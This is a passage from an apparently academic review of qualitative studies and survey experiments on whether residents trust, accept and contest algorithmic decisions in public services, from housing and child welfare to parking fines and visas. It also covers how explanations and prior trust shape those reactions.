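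Fear of reprisal was more explicit in India. Residents of one village said that a local leader had pushed them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. Applicants were still willing to contest decisions, particularly as a group, which may make it harder for an official to single anyone out. Several families would sign a letter together, and when petitions failed, community members sometimes staged a sit-in at the district office.

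Some people lacked the time or money to pursue a case. Indian applicants lost income whenever they travelled to a government office, and officials sometimes claimed never to have received their papers. In the Boston area, people generally had ten days to answer the housing authority's letters. One woman who had followed up on her application for about a decade found that the authority had removed her name, and staff told her to apply again.

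Other people expected officials to ignore them. A Boston-area applicant said that officials do not value the voices of people in communities of colour. After the authority told her twice that she had failed to answer a request for information, she brought in housing lawyers, city councillors and news channels. Her response seems to fit Gamson's prediction that people who lack confidence in the authorities will pressure them.

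Fear and dependence can be added to the earlier rule for when a resident checks a decision. Let r be the chance, in the resident's opinion, that an official will retaliate, and L the loss if that happens. The resident checks when

p × q × B > C + r × L.

Suppose a tenant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of an error (p) and an 80 per cent chance that the authority would correct it (q). If a correction is worth €400 (B), her expected gain from objecting is €256, far more than the €20 it costs. But if she also sees a 5 per cent chance of retaliation (r) that would lose her €6,000 in housing support (L), her expected loss is €300 and she stays silent. A homeowner who saw the same chance of retaliation but could lose only €1,000 would object, because the expected loss would be €50.

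These hypothetical numbers illustrate why each reason for silence needs a different remedy. A lack of time raises C, so a simpler form would help. People who think objecting is futile have a low q and need evidence that the authority corrects mistakes. Dependence makes L large, so even a tenant who is 95 per cent sure that nobody will punish her may keep quiet, and removing all her paperwork would not change her decision. Low trust can lead people to check because they expect errors, or deter them because they expect reprisals.

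British welfare claimants have also been uneasy about the agency they depend on. In *Precarious Experiences* (2024), a study of Universal Credit's online benefit system, one claimant thought it was set up to stop people getting payments. Others worried about where officials might send the information in their online journals.

People who distrust an agency may still object if they trust somebody who can help them. One Boston-area case manager said that clients tended to believe her once she had built a relationship with them, and that she sometimes asked a client's friend to explain what an appeal could achieve. A survey about trust in the housing authority would not measure this relationship. Records of appeals can also be misleading, because some hearings, according to the authority's director, took place only so that staff could explain what an application needed.

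### Contesting a system's purpose

People can also object to what a system is for, even if it made no mistake in their case. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, found complaints about both errors and purpose in a study of an algorithm that a US county had used for more than two years to rank people for scarce housing. The algorithm uses public records to predict whether a person who stays homeless for another year will visit an emergency room more than four times, need inpatient mental health care or go to jail. It gives each person a score from 1 to 10, with higher scores for higher risk.

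The researchers held individual sessions with 12 people who were or had been homeless, four county workers and five staff members of charities that serve homeless people. They used comic strips to present eight parts of the system, from its purpose to how the county collects feedback. Participants gave their ideas about each part before learning what the county had done.

Some participants rejected ranking people at all, because they thought everyone had a right to housing. Others accepted that a shortage might make ranking necessary, but objected to what the county measured. One formerly homeless man thought the ranking gave priority to "people that are causing problems for others" over people who were suffering inwardly, a complaint that correcting his own score would not have resolved.

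A woman in the same study complained that her records dated from an earlier period of homelessness, when she had no family support, whereas her main problem now was her health. She had tried to call the county to update them but could not reach anyone. Once she understood how the scores worked, she planned to send new medical documents. Some charity staff contacted the county after their sessions to raise concerns about the system. The information that prompted this scrutiny came from independent researchers, who spent almost two hours with each participant.

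One participant said that other people avoided the county altogether because of "the trust issue". Another had left a hospital, in pain, after staff searched him three times. Avoiding services can hurt people under this system, because a person who stays away from hospitals leaves fewer records and may get a lower score. Distrust could therefore make a score less accurate and make the person scored less likely to contest it.

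For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom child welfare agencies had investigated and people who worked in the system. The researchers used diagrams to explain how US agencies use predictive models to help decide which families to investigate. In a survey, 26 participants said they did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one said they did.

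Many of these participants' demands went well beyond correcting individual decisions. Some wanted to use data to evaluate the agencies and their staff, or to help parents disprove false claims about themselves. Others would have given the money for the models directly to families. By contrast, Toi Āria's *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, a summary of earlier workshops with 83 people in US child welfare, recommends more transparency and better communication to make people more comfortable with algorithms. In those workshops, distrust of the existing system contributed to discomfort with algorithms.

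The recommendations may differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Stapleton and colleagues note that the earlier team worked with a child welfare agency and asked about specific design choices. Their own team worked independently and asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. A resident who distrusts an agency may seem to want better information about a system only because nobody has offered them the chance to reject it.

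Distrust of an agency is also different from opposition to its software. At one workshop, four child welfare workers agreed that it would be best to abolish the whole child welfare system, but two of them would have kept the predictive tools. One parent wanted to reform the agencies and abolish the tools.

The workshops suggest that distrustful people can both avoid an agency and demand fundamental change. One mother said that communities "hide in their struggles" instead of asking for support. Another had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency then investigated her and removed her child. Parents with such experiences may speak freely in a workshop that the agency does not run but say nothing to their caseworker. Even in this setting, one participant suspected that the researchers had invented the models and wanted to prepare answers to their critics.

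Less hostile interviewees also distinguished between the purposes an algorithm could serve. In *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services*, Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed 13 unemployed migrants in Berlin a translated version of the Work Profiler, a Dutch tool that predicts whether someone will find work within a year. Most did not mind being profiled if the result helped guide them, but one warned against using it to put more pressure on jobseekers.

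Their approval is weak evidence of support for the Dutch tool, because most assumed it would work like the skills tests they had taken before. The Dutch profile also determines who automatically gets a face-to-face appointment. The workshop took place during a training course that the German employment service funded, which may have made some participants reluctant to criticise such services.

### What small samples can establish

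The researchers deliberately looked for people with relevant experience, a method called purposive sampling. This method is good for finding out which reasons people have and how those reasons affect their choices. It can also disprove sweeping claims, because a single distrustful applicant who calls in lawyers and journalists is enough to show that distrust does not always lead to withdrawal.

Small samples are much worse at showing how common a reason is than at revealing that it exists. If researchers interviewed 21 people at random from a population in which 10 per cent feared reprisals, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one interviewee shared this fear. But if three of the 21 mentioned it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 36 per cent. Even that range would not apply to purposive samples, because they are not random.

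Larger surveys can estimate differences between groups, but the available ones measure acceptance rather than scrutiny. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) surveyed 1,462 people in the UK, 48 per cent of whom claimed welfare benefits. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI make welfare decisions. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, while claimants predicted non-claimants' views fairly accurately. Most officials probably do not claim benefits, so they may also misjudge the views of the people they serve.

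The interviews probably underrepresent people who have given up on public services. Kuo and colleagues recruited homeless participants through county workers and charities, Karusala and colleagues relied partly on lawyers and case managers, and Stapleton and colleagues recruited many parents through a group that trains advocates. Most of these participants already knew somebody who could help them speak up. A medical worker in the homelessness study made the same point about the county's services: "You should be worried about who's not in the waiting room."

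## Experiments that vary the task, the stakes and the authority

The Amsterdam officials claimed that residents' suspicion depends on what is at stake. Surveys that compare policy areas, such as the one in Allegheny County, cannot show whether this is true because the areas differ in more than their stakes. In an experiment, researchers can change only one feature of a system and see whether people's answers change.

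"Context" can refer to the consequences of a mistake, which authority is acting or what the technology does. A driver might be unconcerned about a €100 fine but worry about a €20,000 one, trust the city more than the national police, or accept software that advises an inspector but not software that decides alone. A study that compares policing with medicine changes all three at once. Most of the experiments measured acceptance or trust, and only one recorded something close to scrutiny.

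### How the experiments work

In a vignette experiment, researchers write several versions of a short scenario and give each participant one at random. For example, half might read that a local sheriff plans to use a tool, and half that the FBI does. The two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including trust in government, so any difference in their answers comes from either the wording or chance. The method's weakness is that participants are reacting to a written scenario about something that has not happened to them.

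In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between options that differ on several features at once, much as they might compare two phones. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used this method in an online survey of 2,143 UK residents in December 2019. One task concerned how the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, should decide on work visas. A participant might see this pair:

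| Feature | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to government per application | £10 | £100 |
| Appeal against the decision | Possible | Possible |
| Developer of the algorithm | Home Office | University researchers |
| Share of the decision made by the algorithm | 100% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 99% | 80% |
| Details of the algorithm | Available on request | Not public |

Someone who picks Process 1 may care about accuracy, cost or openness, and it is impossible to tell which from a single choice. Each participant made five choices about visas, and the researchers set the systems' features at random, so they could estimate the effect of each feature separately. Averaged over the other features, people chose systems with 99 per cent accuracy 18 percentage points more often than systems with 80 per cent. The lower cost added 8 points, access to details 3 and development by the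 Home Office about 1, which could be chance. If these effects simply add up, Process 1 gains 30 points on an even 50 per cent, so about 80 per cent of people would choose it over Process 2.

Participants had to choose between two systems that both used AI, so the results do not show how many people would have refused both. The British data-sharing experiment has the same limitation.

### What a mistake would cost

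Horvath and colleagues also asked about parking permits. Being wrongly refused one is usually a nuisance, whereas someone wrongly refused a work visa can lose a job and a home in Britain. Half of the participants read that the council issued permits by location, which left officials little discretion. The other half read that it issued them by need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised or lowered the chance that people would choose a system.

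| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of decisions correct instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No details of the algorithm on request | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 25% of the decision instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

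People put slightly less weight on the right to appeal for visas than for parking permits, even though the stakes are higher for visas. They did put more weight on accuracy for visas. The result on appeals may be because British residents apply for parking permits but seldom need a British visa, so they are more likely to be harmed by a parking decision, even if the harm is smaller. The visa and parking tasks also involved different authorities, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the stakes.

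In all three tasks, people cared more about being able to appeal than about being able to get details of the algorithm. This is some evidence that they value opportunities for scrutiny, especially those that could get a decision changed, although people can want a right to appeal and never use it.

High stakes can also make people more accepting of algorithms. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector*, surveyed 2,661 people from a German online panel, randomly assigning each to questions about one of two algorithms. One predicted where burglaries would happen, so that police could watch those areas more closely. The other predicted who would develop skin cancer, so that doctors could screen those patients more often. The researchers measured acceptance on a scale from 0 to 1.

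Average acceptance was 0.62 for policing and 0.66 for skin cancer. Acceptance varied more between people than between these two uses. It was 0.17 to 0.19 higher among people who gave the most importance to security, or to health in the medical version, than among otherwise similar people who gave it the least.

That result concerns people's stake in the problem, not what they would lose through a mistake. A person who fears burglars may want predictive policing, while a person who lives in an area that the software wrongly marks as dangerous may resent it. The officials do not distinguish between these stakes in their claim, although one can raise acceptance and the other can lower it.

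The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* reports a survey of people in England and Wales that the department commissioned in January 2025. A majority supported police use of the technology, and acceptance tended to be higher for investigating severe offences and in higher-risk locations. A false match in a murder inquiry would be much worse for an innocent person than one in a shoplifting case, so people thinking mainly about mistakes might have been more cautious about severe offences. Respondents seem to have thought more about catching the offender, perhaps because few of them expected the police to mistake them for a murderer.

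The German survey's results on suspicion give the officials' claim better support. Wenzelburger and colleagues measured technophobia, a general unease about technology, with ten questions. In the policing version, the most technophobic people scored about 0.6 lower on acceptance than the least technophobic, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 lower in the medical version. People who demanded more transparency from government were also less accepting of the policing algorithm, by up to 0.15, but this demand made no difference to acceptance of the medical one. A wary person may therefore object to one system but not the other. Wenzelburger and colleagues suggest that people see policing as a threat to their liberty, but the contrast could also reflect how they regard police officers and doctors.

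Age made a difference only in the medical version, where older people were less accepting. But the British statistics office found that people over 70 were the most willing to trust AI with medical diagnosis and treatment. The questions and countries differed, but the conflicting results are another reason to doubt that either older or younger people are more suspicious of technology in general.

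### Which authority is acting

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues varied the authority while keeping the technology the same. They surveyed 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Each participant read that either their local sheriff's office or the FBI planned to use an AI tool. In some versions the tool would predict where crime was likely, and in others it would review cases for signs of officer misconduct. Half also read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

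People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also somewhat more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool (0.14 points) and to share personal data to improve it (0.12). Despite this greater trust, support for the plan itself was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff, a difference that could be due to chance. Support averaged 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both slightly below the midpoint.

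The preference for the sheriff came mostly from Republicans, who trusted the sheriff about 0.6 points more than the FBI. Strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. Schiff and colleagues had expected people to prefer officials closer to their own community, but most American sheriffs are Republicans, so some participants may have been responding to party. A Dutch resident comparing the city with the tax office might react differently.

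The warning about resources and expertise had no clear effect on participants' answers. This is surprising, because an agency that doesn't know how to use a tool seems more likely to make mistakes with it. Participants may have trusted the agency to fix the problem, or paid more attention to its name than to the warning.

Wenzelburger and colleagues instead measured how much people already trusted the institutions involved. People with the most trust in parliament, the courts, the police and the public administration scored 0.11 to 0.12 higher on acceptance of the policing algorithm than those with the least. In the medical version, where the questions covered trust in doctors, hospitals and health authorities, the gap was 0.15 to 0.17. These are survey correlations, because researchers cannot randomly assign the trust people already have. Something else, such as a generally hopeful outlook,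 could make a person trust both the police and their software.

People also tend to prefer public bodies to companies. In the UK visa task, participants were 5 points less likely to choose a system if a private company, rather than the Home Office, had developed its algorithm. In Lundgren and Tallberg's newer seven-country experiment, which covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, people tended to favour public rules over self-regulation by companies. That experiment measured preferences about who should control AI, not who should use it.

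### What the technology does

Wenzelburger and colleagues found that people were only slightly more accepting of algorithms that worked well. They showed some participants algorithms that caught between 5 and 15 per cent of burglaries or skin cancers in advance, and others algorithms that caught between 85 and 95 per cent. Acceptance was 0.02 to 0.03 higher in the second group.

The researchers concluded that performance mattered much less than trust and the importance of the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, because their figures for those two attitudes compare people at opposite ends of each scale. A more ordinary difference in trust or importance, of one standard deviation (a common measure of how far answers spread around the average), goes with about 0.03 more acceptance. That is roughly the same as the effect of performance. Still, the performance effect came from an enormous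 improvement, from catching one burglary in ten to catching nine.

A conjoint experiment by some of the same researchers makes the result look even stranger. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, had Germans choose ten times between two algorithms, with the option of having no algorithm. The algorithms differed in how many cases they caught, how transparent they were, whether the people affected had a say in their design, and how much they cost each household (€6, €12 or €18 a year). This time performance mattered most, and people were willing to give up transparency if the algorithm caught 4 to 6 more cases in every hundred.

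König and colleagues ran this experiment twice, first on policing with about 600 people and then on both policing and skin cancer with 2,661. The second experiment matches *Algorithms in the public sector* in sample size, source and topics, so both papers apparently analyse the same survey. Participants seem to have cared about performance when they could compare two figures, such as 15 and 5 per cent, but not to have known whether a single figure was good. Few people know how many burglaries software ought to predict. In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human expert predicted only 2.1 per cent, but even this made no difference to their choices.

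This is discouraging for a city that publishes an accuracy figure. A resident who reads that a camera is right 90 per cent of the time may not know whether to be reassured, and so may have no reason to ask questions.

The German participants valued transparency, but the kind hardly mattered to them. They rated thorough testing by independent experts no more highly than an arrangement in which the police understood the general logic of their own software. The difference matters for scrutiny because independent testers can find faults that the police would rather not discuss. Trade-offs also varied little between policing and skin cancer. König and colleagues note that people might choose differently if an algorithm had harmed them or if they had more at stake, but they tested neither condition.

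Acceptance also depends on how much the technology decides. Biały and colleagues describe a German experiment from 2020 in which people saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. Horvath and colleagues found a weaker version of this preference. For visas, people were 4 points more likely to choose a system in which officials made 75 per cent of the decision than one in which they made none of it. For parking permits by location, the difference was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

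The exception was the parking scheme in which officials judged need and caring responsibilities. People there seemed to prefer officials to make 25 per cent of the decision, and giving officials a larger share brought no clear benefit. Perhaps they expected software to treat similar neighbours more consistently than officials with a lot of discretion would. But the 4-point preference for 25 per cent is statistically weak, and the researchers did not ask people for their reasons. The result hints that people may sometimes want software to restrain officials, and it would need to be replicated before anyone based a policy on it.

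The purpose of a decision may matter more. In *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, Raviv (2025) found through experiments in a national US survey that people accept algorithms more readily in decisions designed to assist people. This could explain some of the unease about criminal justice, but a decision's purpose does not determine its stakes. A parking fine punishes people but costs them little, while software that ranks homeless people for housing is meant to help but can leave somebody on the street.

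Schiff and colleagues found no overall difference in support between using AI to predict crime and using it to detect police misconduct, although people wary of police surveillance might have welcomed AI that monitors officers. Preferences differed modestly by party. Democrats leaned towards monitoring the police and Republicans towards predicting crime, although Democrats were more supportive of both uses overall.

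### Benefits, risks and the feeling of control

The UK permit experiment, both German experiments and the sheriff experiment took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many participants had probably never knowingly used AI, and the researchers mostly described systems that made predictions or processed forms. Newer experiments test how people respond when they learn more about what AI can do for a government and what could go wrong.

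Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three vignettes, about tax returns, welfare applications and the risk of releasing defendants on bail. For each topic, they were randomly assigned one of five versions. In one version, people did the work. In another, AI did it with clear benefits, such as faster tax refunds. The other three described the same benefits, but each added a different problem: the state could no longer manage without the AI, citizens could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it made them.

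Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, and people apparently welcomed the quicker service. But their average sense of losing control over decisions also rose, from 4.14 in the human version to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this increase.

When the vignettes described the problems as well, trust fell below its level in the human version. The sense of losing control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, depending on the problem. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people then wanted the state to use less AI. The pattern was similar for tax, welfare and bail, even though a delayed refund is much less serious than a wrongful stay in prison. This counts against the idea that reactions depend mainly on the stakes, at least when people read about someone else's case.

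The wording probably enlarged these effects. The human version of the tax vignette emphasises slow, tedious work and careless mistakes, which makes the AI look good by comparison. By contrast, in the version about challenging decisions, machines handle the first round of objections and a taxpayer has to sue before a human clerk will look at the case. The vignette calls this a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Participants were reacting to a system that had already failed, and a more neutral warning would probably have alarmed them less.

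Wuttke and colleagues also tested the vignettes on a separate group of 301 people, using questions more closely related to scrutiny. Those who read that decisions were hard to challenge agreed less that they could effectively contest unfair treatment by the state. Those who read about secrecy agreed more that it is difficult to scrutinise how the government reaches its decisions. Both kinds of information reduced trust, but neither necessarily makes people check more. A newspaper story about an unaccountable system could lead people to expect more errors (a higher p in the earlier model of checking) but fewer corrections (a lower q), so that more people oppose the system but fewer bother to object.

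A field experiment that began in February 2023 tested whether information about AI has a lasting effect on opinions. More than 1,500 American online workers did a short paid job reading and rating experts' comments about either AI or fashion. Several days later, they answered an apparently unrelated survey. Workers who had read mostly favourable comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely than those who had read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who had read mostly unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Even workers who were initially sceptical became more favourable after reading about benefits. But the comments had little effect on opinions about using AI in decisions about punishing individuals, such as parole decisions, where support was lowest to begin with.

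The same experiment also recorded how the workers behaved after they applied for a better-paid version of the job and learned that either an algorithm or a member of staff had accepted or rejected them. Rejection by an algorithm did not change their views on government AI. But workers who had dealt with the algorithm were less satisfied and put less effort into the job, whatever answers they gave about public policy in the later survey.

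When the workers could comment on the decision, 36 per cent did so, and 76 per cent of those who commented had been rejected. If the researchers rejected half of the workers, about 55 per cent of the rejected workers commented, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. Only two dollars were at stake, and commenting took a moment and was much easier than filing an objection. Still, the difference suggests that a bad result prompts people to question a decision even when their general opinion of algorithms stays the same.

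### High stakes, acceptance and checking

People with a lot to lose may check a system even if they approve of it. Hosts interviewed about Amsterdam's proposed rental software said the size of the penalty would affect whether they paid for legal advice. The earlier model, in which a resident checks if p × q × B is greater than C, shows how the stakes could have this effect.

Suppose a host who likes the rental software thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it has made a mistake and an 80 per cent chance that the city would correct one. If the penalty is €21,750, the maximum in the interviews, her expected gain from checking is €870. A driver who dislikes parking cameras thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his €100 fine is wrong and is equally confident that the city would correct it, so his expected gain is €40. If each values the time needed to check at €80, the host will check,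 but the driver will pay his fine without checking.

These numbers are hypothetical, and the experiments on public systems cannot confirm the prediction because their participants had no decision of their own to check. Researchers could test it by sending people realistic letters that differ only in a randomly assigned penalty, asking whether they approve of the system, and recording who opens the evidence. If larger penalties led more people to open the evidence but left approval unchanged, stakes would have an effect on scrutiny that surveys of acceptance cannot detect.

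## Experiments on explanations and prior trust

Amsterdam officials said that a lack of trust can lead residents to reject the city's explanations and justifications. Researchers can test part of this claim by giving only some people an explanation and comparing the two groups' reactions. Most of these experiments measure trust or perceived fairness, so they usually don't show whether anyone went on to check the decision.

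### Refused visas, fraud suspicions and parking fines

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared two kinds of openness. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can examine it, and explainable if people can learn why it reached a decision. He tested both in a scenario about a refused visa application, where officials had little discretion, and in one about suspected welfare fraud, where they had a lot.

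Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible did. It also somewhat increased trust in the human decision-maker, so people's opinions of the software and the official using it were not entirely separate. But the effects of openness differed between the two scenarios, so a city cannot assume that an explanation that reassures visa applicants would also reassure people under suspicion.

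Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanations again raised trust, but this time accessibility mattered too. The effects were larger where officials had more discretion.

The closest experiment to the Amsterdam camera cars is a master's thesis on parking fines in Rotterdam, which uses a similar system. Zijlstra (2023), in *Why did I receive a parking fine?*, gave each resident one of four scenarios and found that explanation increased trust in the institution's competence, while access increased trust in both its competence and its benevolence.

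If that difference is real, access might encourage more checking than explanation does, because people who think the city is benevolent may expect it to correct its own errors.

### Advice on reporting fraud to the police

The Dutch police have an online tool that assesses reports of trade fraud, such as fake web shops, and advises people whether to file a report. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2021) built a mock version for *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*. Every participant saw the same recommendation, followed by the explanation assigned to their group. They then decided whether to file a report, so the experiment recorded a choice as well as an opinion.

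The first experiment tested three types of explanation with 717 participants. A procedural explanation described how the algorithm worked, a rationale gave the reason for the specific recommendation, and a third version combined the two. According to the final article, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), each of the three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, added instructions on how to get the result they wanted. These instructions had a limited further effect on trust.

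The article suggests that people may respond to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. An earlier account of the research, Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, however, reports that specific reasons had a substantial effect and procedural information only a small one. Both accounts report that explanations helped on average, but they support different advice about what a city should write in its letters.

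Utrecht University reports that, before the researchers rewrote the real tool's messages, 72 per cent of users whom it advised not to report a crime filed a report anyway, compared with 9.4 per cent of people who received specific reasons in the experiment. Most of that gap may be unrelated to the explanation, because the real users thought that a seller had cheated them, whereas the participants were filling in a survey about an invented case.

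The university calls the specific reasons a "justifications explanation", but some of them, such as the police listing a shop as trustworthy, explain the advice without justifying it.

### Which reasons make a decision seem fairer

A larger German experiment separates the effect of receiving any reason from the effect of its content. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people official decisions about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Each participant read either that the decisions were fully automated or that an official had signed them.

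The letters also gave different reasons. In the daycare case, one version told the mother only that the authority could not offer her a place. Another added that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, which gave her no useful information. A third gave the general criteria. The last two applied these criteria to her case. One said that her chosen centres were full, and the other said that she might have received an offer if she had included centres further away.

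Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the rating, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| What the letter added | Automated decision | Official's decision |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the authority followed the regulations | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| The general criteria | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | +1.10 | +0.74 |
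| The criteria and why this case failed | +1.22 | +0.82 |

The empty statement improved people's views of automated decisions, but only about a quarter as much as the most specific reasons did. Without reasons, people rated an automated decision nearly 0.6 points less fair than an official's. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points when the letter explained why the case had failed.

The participants judged letters addressed to other people, and the cases had simple causes, such as a full daycare centre. A prediction built from dozens of weak correlations would be harder to explain in two sentences. A mother who needed the daycare place might also be less impressed by the explanation.

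### Promises about safeguards

In Belgium, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest had much less success with information about safeguards. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, they told participants about three federal AI projects, one to recognise damaged roads, one to pick out suspicious tax returns, and one to follow crowds at events through their mobile phones. Everyone also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and that it was not always clear how AI reached a decision.

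In the first experiment, the researchers divided people into 12 groups. Some groups read that data lawyers would supervise the projects, some read that the government must make AI decisions fully explainable and use AI in citizens' interest, and some read where the data came from. Other groups read combinations of these texts or none of them. The second experiment had eight groups and covered human review, checks for discrimination and secure data storage.

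The texts made little difference to trust in the projects or support for them. Combining the texts on discrimination and security may have helped slightly, but the researchers did not consider that result robust. With so many groups, they could have missed small effects of a single text, though an effect as large as that of the specific reasons in Germany should have been easier to detect.

Existing attitudes predicted people's answers much better. People who were more concerned about privacy consistently trusted and supported the projects less and were less willing to share data. People who had experienced discrimination also trusted and supported the projects less. Those who trusted the government or AI were more willing to share data.

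Participants in the Belgian experiments received different information from those in the Dutch and German ones, which may explain why the results look inconsistent. The Belgian participants read general promises about a whole programme. One promise was that AI decisions would be explainable, but there was no decision to explain. The police and daycare experiments gave people the reason for one particular result. Kleizen and colleagues make a similar distinction, recommending explainable AI for a system's immediate users while warning governments not to expect quick effects on the general public.

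A city that publishes its ethical principles should therefore not expect the response that a good letter giving reasons might get. The comparison also covers different countries and questions, so nobody has shown that the difference in response is due entirely to the contrast between promises and reasons. An experiment that randomly gave people promises, reasons or both would test this.

### How to test whether distrust blocks an explanation

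An explanation can have a large average effect even if it does not work for distrustful people. In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 residents rate a decision from 0 to 100. A random half of the 600 who trusted the city beforehand receive an explanation, as do a random half of the 400 who did not.

| Trust beforehand | Residents | Average rating without explanation | Average rating with explanation | Effect |
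|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Low | 400 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 48 | 54 | +6 |

The explanation had no effect on 400 people, as the Amsterdam officials would expect. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that explanations work.

Statisticians call this pattern moderation, because prior trust changes the effect of the explanation. They test for it by adding an interaction to a regression:

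Y = b₀ + b₁E + b₂T + b₃(E × T).

Y is the rating. E is 1 for people who received the explanation and 0 for everyone else. T is 1 for people with high prior trust and 0 for those with low trust. In the table, b₀ is 30, b₁ is 0, b₂ is 30 and b₃ is 10. The officials' claim is about b₃, the extra benefit that trusting people get from the explanation. If the claim is right, b₃ is positive and b₁, the explanation's effect on distrustful people, is close to zero or negative.

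Kleizen and colleagues' finding that prior attitudes predict trust is closer to a measure of b₂. Distrustful people can rate a decision lower than trusting people do and still benefit just as much from an explanation. If the explanation in the table had raised their rating from 30 to 40, they would have gained as much as the trusting group but remained the least satisfied people in the city. An official who met them only afterwards could easily conclude that they had rejected the explanation.

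Researchers have to measure prior trust before they show the explanation, because the explanation may change it. If they ask afterwards, distrustful people whom the explanation persuaded will describe themselves as trusting. Only those it failed to persuade will remain in the distrustful group, so it will seem not to work on distrustful people. Henning and Langenbach asked about attitudes to the administration at the end of their survey, so those answers could not reliably show whether the explanation's effect depends on prior trust. Zijlstra tested perceived fairness, not prior trust, as a moderator, and measured it after people had read the scenario.

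The test also needs many participants. With equal numbers of trusting and distrustful people, detecting a difference in effect between the two groups that is as large as the average effect takes about four times the sample needed to detect the average effect. Few suitable studies exist, since only 12.4 per cent of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed used survey experiments on any topic.

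### A Belgian test with data sharing

In *Is everything under control?*, two of the Belgian researchers, Kleizen and Van Dooren, did measure trust first. They asked 402 Flemish adults nine questions about their trust in the federal government, then had them all read about a proposed system that would make it easier for public services to request people's data from each other and from private companies.

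The researchers varied two things. One was a text saying that the government was also working on a project to give citizens more control over who could see their data. The other was an exercise in which people ticked which organisations they would allow to see eight types of data, including tax records and fines. One group received both, another received the text and a plain list of the eight types, and a third received only the exercise.

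The people who received both the text and the list trusted the system least. They had read a reassuring promise of control, followed by a long list of sensitive data that the authorities could request. Kleizen and Van Dooren suggest that this list may have seemed threatening, in which case openness about the data outweighed the promise.

Prior trust made a large difference to support for the system in the two groups that received only one component. The researchers measured support from 0 to 100. Their regression implies that each extra unit of prior trust, a little more than one standard deviation, went with about 10 more points of support in each of these groups, but only about 2 more in the group that received both components.

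This happened mainly because distrustful people who did the exercise and read the text trusted and supported the system more than distrustful people who did the exercise alone. The two groups differed only in whether they saw the text, so the distrustful participants had apparently not dismissed the government's information, which counts against a simple version of claim 5.

This is a single small, exploratory result. The researchers also tested whether other attitudes moderated the effect, which made a chance finding more likely, and they had no control group that received neither component. Participants knew the exercise was hypothetical. More importantly, the text described a data-sharing project and did not explain a decision that had gone against anyone. A distrustful driver might welcome a promise of control over his data but still ignore a letter explaining his fine.

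The full package also left people with the most concerns about government data projects, although their support and trust in the system were the highest. Low prior trust did not appear to change the package's effect on these concerns. Kleizen and Van Dooren speculate that more information and a sense of control made people feel able to be critical. If so, a city can gain trust without making its residents less watchful, which researchers would miss if they measured only trust.

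### Why a distrustful reader might reject an explanation

An explanation of a decision usually comes from the authority that made it, so anyone who doubts that authority's honesty has reason to doubt the explanation too. One person in the Belgian experiments called privacy "the magic word government uses when it suits them", and a longer text about privacy would probably not have helped.

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why this can be reasonable. Two drivers each think there is a 50 per cent chance that their fine is wrong, and each receives a convincing explanation from the city. The first believes that the city could write a convincing explanation for 90 per cent of correct fines but only 30 per cent of wrong ones, so she should now think the chance of an error is 25 per cent. The second believes that the city would write an equally convincing explanation whether the fine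 was correct or wrong, so he should still think the chance is 50 per cent.

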